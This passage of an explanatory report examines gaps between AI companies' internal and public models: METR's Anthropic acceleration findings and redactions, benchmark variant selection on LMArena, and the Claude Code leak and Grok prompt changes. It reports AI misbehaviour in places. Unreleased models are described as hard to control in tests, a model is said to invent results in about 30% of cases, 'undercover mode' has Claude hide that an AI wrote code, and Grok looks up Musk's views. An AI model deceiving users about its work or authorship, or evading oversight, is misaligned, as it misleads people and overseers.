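| Access to models | The most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | The model due for release, with visible reasoning | None to unreleased models |
| Other evidence | Non-public information on abilities, internal use, monitoring and progress | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Internal research data and about 15 interviews |
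| Company's control over the result | Could redact its information or leave silently | Could review and edit the text | Could redact any non-public information |

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. News reports sometimes left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

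The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to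 benchmarks less than its competitors do. The low end of the range would mean hardly any acceleration, so the public evidence alone does not establish a doubling.

METR also had evidence that the public did not. It disclosed in the opening note to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted material: intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR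 had reached any conclusion on this.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. Readers can examine the range of estimates for the rate, but they have to rely almost entirely on METR's word for the 80% figure.

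Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and a reader cannot tell which one explains the redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He accepted the redactions if the investigation could not have happened without them, but thought Congress should want to see the full version.

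METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, so readers know that important evidence is missing. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why with a simple model. She treats the overall ability of AI systems as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If each had contributed half of the old rate of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

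Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas model. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress then varies with the square root of researchers' work, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much work. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks it may take around ten times as much work after several months of acceleration.

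Anthropic employees gave a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack, putting their personal speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run. Cotra's calculation makes the poll result less surprising, but it is based on the doubling, so it cannot confirm that the doubling happened.

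The possible size of the advantage matters to outsiders even if the exact multiple is wrong. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now tried many more. People with access to the best internal model can use it to build the next one, while competitors and academic researchers can use only the models on sale.

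### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic gave its own account of this acceleration in the August 2026 risk report, which has a public version and a longer private one. METR saw both, so it could compare them.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

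The public statement agreed with the central estimate, so it was not false, and Anthropic had some reason to write "not yet" because it thought the estimate was probably too high. But readers would have taken the statement to mean that the company was confident it had not reached two, when it had privately called exceeding two plausible. Publishing that private assessment would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, so concern about helping competitors does not easily explain the omission.

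The factor of two is particularly important under Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the company reaches a threshold of dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. A company that puts its figure just under two is therefore below the threshold, but if it admits the figure may be over two, it has to explain why it hasn't reached the threshold.

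In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two disagreed about how close Anthropic was to its own limits. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

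METR (2026) had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size, its questions and how it framed them. So the public may get a less complete account of a company's internal models, as in August, and even the full argument may be weak, as METR judged the one in the February report to be.

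### How to measure the release gap

The release gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one, measured in ability or time. Outsiders normally can't calculate it because they don't know what models the company has or when staff began using them. For Anthropic, METR's assessment gives index scores for a series of internal snapshots and the date when most employees could use each one.

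With such a series, anyone can work out the gap on any day by subtracting the highest score among the models available to the public from the highest score among the snapshots available to most staff. The daily gaps can then be averaged over a whole period. If Heron's staff had a model six points ahead for 20 days, and the company then released it and had nothing better for ten days, the average gap over the 30 days would be four points.

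Brinton did this for Anthropic in *If it's not safe for the public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He compared the models day by day from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got a snapshot labelled "Model 4". The average gap was about five index points, or 5.4 when he accounted for the weeks in June when the public lost access to Fable. An increase is to be expected, because the withdrawal made the public's best model weaker while the internal models stayed the same. Brinton used the result to argue for a rule tying internal use to public release.

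Index points are easier to interpret when converted into months of past progress. Epoch AI set the scale of its original index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. That is 20 points in just under 14 months, or about one and a half points a month. Five points would equal a little over three months of progress at that pace, or less than two months if progress is now twice as fast. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's version of the index may not have exactly the same scale.

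Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the index scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The paper puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. The Mythos Preview figure is projected from the index, not measured on tasks that long, so it may be far off. If it is roughly right, Anthropic's employees could hand over much larger pieces of work during the spring than customers could.

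Anthropic staff got Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could buy Fable, while OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Fable was probably better than the February snapshot that Anthropic staff started with. But staff could have moved on to something newer by then, so the release dates alone aren't enough to work out the gap in ability between staff and public models on a given day.

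Internal models also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Adding the internal snapshots makes that belief much harder to defend. The estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The public had some warning, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

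Five points may understate Anthropic's advantage. METR dated the snapshots by when most employees could use them, so any smaller group with earlier access had a larger lead. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to that limit. Nor does a score reflect how much a person can use the model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary customers have. He gives no calculation for that number, but employees without usage limits can run many more copies of a model for much longer.

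A high benchmark score does not guarantee an equal advantage in real work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to more complex work. The five-point figure is also an average for one company over seven months. Nobody appears to have published a similar series of internal snapshots for OpenAI, so public information about its release gap comes from occasional disclosures and what employees tell journalists.

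### Models that may stay inside

Mills reported for Axios that, in late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether the companies should keep new frontier models for internal use only or stop training them altogether.

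Some of the claims about ability can be checked, because people outside the companies can examine the mathematics without having the models. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with a research version of Claude that customers cannot use, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. The claims about control are harder to assess, because they come from unnamed sources describing tests that outsiders have not seen, although the July incidents make them easier to believe. Some of the sources thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop.

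Anthropic replied to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's reply, since the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had kept internal. It also fits METR's earlier argument that a model can do harm before its release. If companies never released their best models, the release gap would keep growing as long as internal progress continued, and a system card for the newest public model would describe something less and less like the technology the company was using.

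That leaves more of the checking to the companies' own monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI accepted that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. If OpenAI has done what it describes, it has fixed part of the problem that the July test exposed, because staff variants are now checked more like public products.

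Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

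## Llama 4 Maverick: the version tested was not the version released

In April 2025 Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score that a different variant had earned. That variant had come second on LMArena, a popular public ranking of chatbots based on tests by visitors to its website. Anyone could download Maverick, but nobody outside Meta could get the variant that visitors had tested. The scores are now out of date. Epoch AI, in *Llama 4 Maverick*, ranks the model 160th of the 248 it tracks.

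### How LMArena turns votes into a score

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking by average win rate would favour a model that had mostly faced weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI system the strength score that best fits all the votes. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method infers that A would usually beat C, even if A and C have never met. It also assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each system performs, an assumption central to the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

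People often call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating system. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their contests, leaving ties aside:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead gives a win rate of 64%, because 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A 17-point lead gives only 52%, so models many places apart on the leaderboard can be nearly equal.

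The votes record which answer people like, and people may like an answer for its length or layout. LMArena therefore offers a setting called style control, which is meant to separate the content of an answer from its presentation.

### A score of 1417

Meta released Maverick on Saturday 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 on LMArena. That score placed the entry above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta had disclosed that the score came from another version, but the wording was easy to miss. Simon Willison told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print.

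Users who talked to both versions noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. *Llama 4* (2025), published in the newsletter Interconnects, called the LMArena version's character "juvenile" and described the model on other services as smart, with a reasonable tone. Researchers also found fine print in Meta's materials that described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality".

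A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. LMArena replied, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model customised to appeal to voters. It also released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and promised to score the public version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The label was also accurate, but visitors could not tell from it that the freely available model was different.

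The Decoder (2025) reported that, in the contests LMArena released, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena controlled for style, that version fell from second place to fifth, so presentation explains some of its success but probably not all. The released version was in 32nd place by 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that score differences on the leaderboard were often marginal, and that some older models ranked above widely used versions of Claude. On Epoch AI's index, the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out. It was a respectable model, but Meta had advertised it as more popular with voters than it was.

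A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained its models on the benchmarks' test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's work on generative AI, denied this and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). His account supports the charge that Meta swapped models but doesn't support the rumour about training. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

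### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had tested many other variants before the launch. LMArena let companies enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Singh and colleagues studied this practice using data from 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private variants, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity.

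"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta on LMArena's main leaderboard, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on its image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are uncertain because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong, but LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

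Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on LMArena. They disclosed this and ran an experiment with Cohere's models. They entered the same small model twice, without telling LMArena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which did well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score of each pair would have gained several places in the ranking.

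Private testing also gives a company data, because a company that runs its own model can record every request voters send to it. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result does not show how much a company would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but seeing what voters ask still helps a company please them.

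### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose the maker of Heron enters five equally good variants, each with a true score of 1200. Each gets a limited number of votes, so luck moves the measured scores a little, to 1193, 1204, 1188, 1216 and 1199. The average is still 1200, but the company publishes only the 1216. The published score is therefore 16 points too high, even though nobody altered a vote.

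The expected error grows with the number of attempts. The table assumes that each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way. The intervals in Cohere's test of identical models were about that wide.

| Equally good variants tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
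| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, which is small but enough to gain places where many models have similar scores. If the variants differ in quality, the best score will exceed the average by more, and some of that gap will reflect a real difference in quality. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that, in that case, a company with weaker models on average can outrank a company with stronger ones if the weaker company alone can test several variants and pick the best.

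The study's estimate of the advantage is its weakest part. It puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures cannot come from the same assumptions, because by the arithmetic behind the table, the first requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second requires about 27.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed this estimate, correctly noting that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A gain of 11 points would be expected if luck moved each score by about five points. LMArena also argued that the two scores for Cohere's identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary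 noise. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise.

LMArena added that helping companies find their best model is a good thing, and that larger laboratories enter more variants because they develop more. It said that any provider could enter several variants if there was room, under a policy public since March 2024. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The argument that new votes remove the error is sound as long as they go to the variant that won. But the public got a different variant of Maverick, so more votes on the experimental one would only have produced a more precise score for a model that nobody could use.

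### What the leaderboard requires now

In its reply, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick hardly fits that description, so either the rule was unclear or LMArena had not enforced it. On 27 May, LMArena (2025) issued a policy that defined a public model as one with downloadable weights, a generally available API or a public service such as a chatbot app. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel before release, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Since September 2025, a "preliminary" tag has applied to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

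By 2026, Arena's rules required the tested and released versions to match. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a company may get a score at launch for a model available only on Arena if it promises general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena determines that the two differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The April policy also let companies choose a system prompt for Arena, which still allowed a smaller difference between the tested and released systems. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* omits that permission.

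The requirement relies on the company's word, and the policy describes no technical method for checking compliance. Companies may also still test several private variants and see the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time.

Arena does sometimes separate variants that share a name. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but 1 July was the day the public regained access to Fable, with its new classifier. The recalculated scores therefore exclude votes on the version sold in June.

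### The two versions of OpenAI's o3

A similar gap appeared in OpenAI's results the same month, though OpenAI handled it more openly. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests whose puzzles are easy for people and were then hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) announced that an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second test, estimates that these runs cost $200 and $20,000 per puzzle.

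OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the public version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the puzzles it finished tended to be the easier ones.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computing power for each answer, could handle images, and had further training for use in chat and other products. OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the public version directly on the test. ARC Prize had mentioned the use of the public training puzzles in December, and it added a notice to its original post on release day. Several things changed at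 once, so the scores do not show how much each contributed to the drop.

In both cases the published score was real, but the public could not get the model that earned it. ARC Prize was describing a model that nobody could yet buy, and it corrected the record the day the model went on sale. Meta used its score to promote a different model, which people could download the same day. The o3 results have since been surpassed, and Epoch AI lists best scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 96% on ARC-AGI-2.

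### If the test had been about safety

Neither company was reporting a safety audit, and nothing in the Maverick case suggests that Meta swapped models in its safety tests. A misleading rank on LMArena may lead a business to choose the wrong chatbot, but people could be hurt if a company gave auditors a variant that refused dangerous requests and sold one that did not. The audit could accurately describe the variant tested, but customers would be using a different one.

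Selective reporting could mislead in a similar way. If Heron's maker tested ten snapshots for how often they helped with dangerous requests and published only the lowest rate, the model would look safer than it is, even if all ten were equally safe. Publishing the highest rate, as Anthropic did for some Claude Opus 4.7 figures, would err towards caution. Readers therefore need to know how many variants a company tested and how it chose the figure it published.

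Outsiders caught the Maverick substitution because they could use both versions. Anyone could prompt the experimental version on LMArena, and Meta had published the weights of the released one. With a closed model, the public usually cannot prompt the snapshot that auditors tested, so they have nothing to compare with the released product. Auditors who keep the model's answers to their tests could check for substitution by comparing them statistically with the public version's answers, but a difference in refusals may be much harder to spot than heavy use of emoticons.

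## Claude Code and Grok: the same model under different instructions

In March 2026 a packaging error revealed that Anthropic's staff used a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, with instructions that customers did not have. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed political bias in its chatbot Grok on changes that someone at the company made to the system prompt without permission.

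### How Claude Code's source code got out

Claude Code lets programmers have Claude read and edit their files and run commands. Some of its abilities come from the model and others from the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and connects it to tools. On 31 March 2026, Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed that the latest public release included a source map, a file that links a compressed program back to its original code. The leak contained about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic removed the release, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

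Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said the files contained no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that it was taking steps to prevent a repeat. The files did not contain Claude's weights either. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of the tool in February 2025. In its statement, Anthropic did not discuss the differences between the staff and public versions.

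### What the employee flag changed

The code contains a flag that marks a copy of the program as an employee's. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a detailed reading of the code, Anthropic sets the flag when it builds the program, and the build process deletes the staff-only sections from the public release. A customer who took the public program apart would therefore not have found those sections, but the source map included them, along with the engineers' comments.

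Vibehackers (2026), in *I Analyzed All 512,000 Lines of Claude Code's Leaked Source*, reproduced many of the instructions. The main differences were these:

| | Public build | Staff build |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting results | Nothing added | Report failed tests, and admit to skipping a check |
| Finishing a task | Nothing added | Run the code or its tests before calling the task complete |
| User's mistakes | Nothing added | Point out misconceptions and nearby bugs |
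| Comments in code | Nothing added | Write none unless the reason for the code is unclear |
| Style | Be extra concise | Use full sentences that someone returning to the task can follow |
| Length | No word limits | Up to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needs more |
| Models | Those on sale | Also a list of staff-only models, which Anthropic could change remotely |

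The staff build could therefore use different weights as well as different instructions. It also had a voice mode and a few internal tools, such as one for changing settings, which Kuberwastaken (2026) marked as internal only in *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm*.

Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the code also contained dozens of switches for other unreleased features that looked finished, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Several of these features had switches separate from the employee flag. The code shows that Anthropic had built them, but not how many employees could use them.

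### Undercover mode

When an Anthropic employee works on code outside a list of the company's private projects, Claude Code turns on a setting Anthropic named "undercover mode". It instructs Claude to describe its changes as a human developer would and to leave out internal codenames, unreleased version numbers, the phrase "Claude Code" and any mention of being an AI. The program also omits the line that normally credits Claude as an author. Employees can force the mode on in private projects but cannot turn it off in public ones.

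A comment in the code says the mode has no off switch, to guard against leaks of model codenames. "Inside Claude Code" suggests that the mode may let Anthropic test unannounced models without revealing them. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes Alex Kim, an independent developer, who accepted hiding codenames but objected to making the AI pose as a person. The magazine asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply.

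Kim's distinction is sound, because Anthropic could have kept its new models secret by banning codenames and version numbers, without also telling Claude to hide that an AI had written the code. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* (2026) treats the missing disclosure as a side effect of protecting the codenames. Whatever the reason, maintainers of public projects may want to know when they are reviewing AI-written code. Vibehackers inferred that Anthropic's staff were already making undisclosed AI contributions "at scale", but the leaked code contains the instructions for undercover mode and no record of how often anyone used it.

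### Whether staff had a better product

Vibehackers concluded that employees had a "fundamentally more capable, more honest" tool and that the public had a "deliberately dumbed-down subset". The code proves that the instructions differed, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic deliberately made the public version worse.

Engineers commented "un-gate once validated on external via A/B" beside two of the staff instructions, those about checking work and pointing out mistakes. An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. Anthropic evidently planned to try these instructions on staff, test them on some customers and then give them to everyone. In July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described a similar process to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. She said that employees and some early customers get new features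 first, and that Anthropic releases a feature only if enough people keep using it. Testing software on staff is normal and keeps many bad ideas from reaching customers.

At least one of the staff instructions was a bad idea. On 16 April Anthropic gave customers the limits of 25 and 100 words, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no problems. Its engineers then ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the limits on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Vibehackers had found the same limits in the staff build in March, so employees had probably been using a version that was slightly worse in this respect.

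The instruction to report results faithfully is harder to dismiss. A comment beside it gives a false-claims rate of 29–30% for a model called Capybara v8, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Vibehackers took this to mean that Anthropic knew its model invented results almost a third of the time and protected only its own staff. But neither Vibehackers nor "Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing" explains how Anthropic measured the rate. Both also link Capybara to models already on sale, whereas Nolan reported that a leaked draft announcement used the name for Mythos, which customers could not yet buy. If the comment refers to Mythos, customers did not need the fix because they did not have the model.

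If Anthropic was already selling Capybara v8, the delay is more troubling, because customers had the faulty model without the fix. Even then, Anthropic had some reason to test the wording. In the same instruction, it also tells Claude not to add needless disclaimers to results it has confirmed, so the engineers apparently worried about making Claude too cautious.

### Faults that staff did not see

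Separate staff builds have another disadvantage, which became clear that spring. From early March, customers complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It told users about this in the program, and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude then kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
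- On 16 April it added the word limits.

Anthropic wrote that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified". InfoQ (2026) attributes this partly to staff using different builds. Anthropic said the bug was hard to reproduce because of an experiment that ran only inside the company and a change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning. It also promised to have more employees use "the exact public build", which suggests it thought the difference between builds mattered.

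Customers found evidence that staff had missed. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the two accounts closely matched. Testing features on staff protects customers from some faults, but employees who never use the public version cannot notice its problems.

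Customers did not all get the same instructions either. According to a Reddit user cited in The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a version of Claude Code released on 2 April checked whether people connecting through a proxy were in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. It recorded the result in barely visible changes to the system prompt. These changes were apparently meant to pass information to Anthropic, not to alter Claude's answers, but Anthropic did not tell users about them. It withdrew the feature after the Reddit post caused an outcry.

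### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. In February 2025 users noticed that it was avoiding unflattering material about Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that an employee had, without asking anyone, instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out, according to the TechCrunch article *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do (quoted by Willison).

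The second change was easier to notice. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X, even when people asked about something else. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", violated its policies and values. The company did not name the person responsible.

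This time xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a log of changes, and to prevent employees from altering a prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who changed the prompt had got round the existing review process. xAI also said it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

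Outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody in charge approved the changes, and the company has an obvious reason to blame an individual. But even by its own account, twice in three months one person was able to alter what the public version of Grok wrote about politics, and in May the controls meant to prevent this failed.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users had found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch got similar results on other topics, including abortion and immigration. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and asked which side it supported,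 in one word. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict.

Grok displayed its searches and a version of its reasoning, so nobody had to extract a secret prompt to discover this. xAI did not blame an employee. Its explanation, which Willison reproduced, was that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to reason that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that.

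If this is right, Grok could favour its owner's views without anyone writing an instruction to do so. xAI still responded by changing the prompt, which it posted on GitHub. It told Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for answers to such questions. xAI later added "even when asked", according to Willison (2025). These changes may have stopped the searches, but they did not remove whatever in the model's training had made Musk's opinions seem relevant.

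### What a test of the weights would have missed

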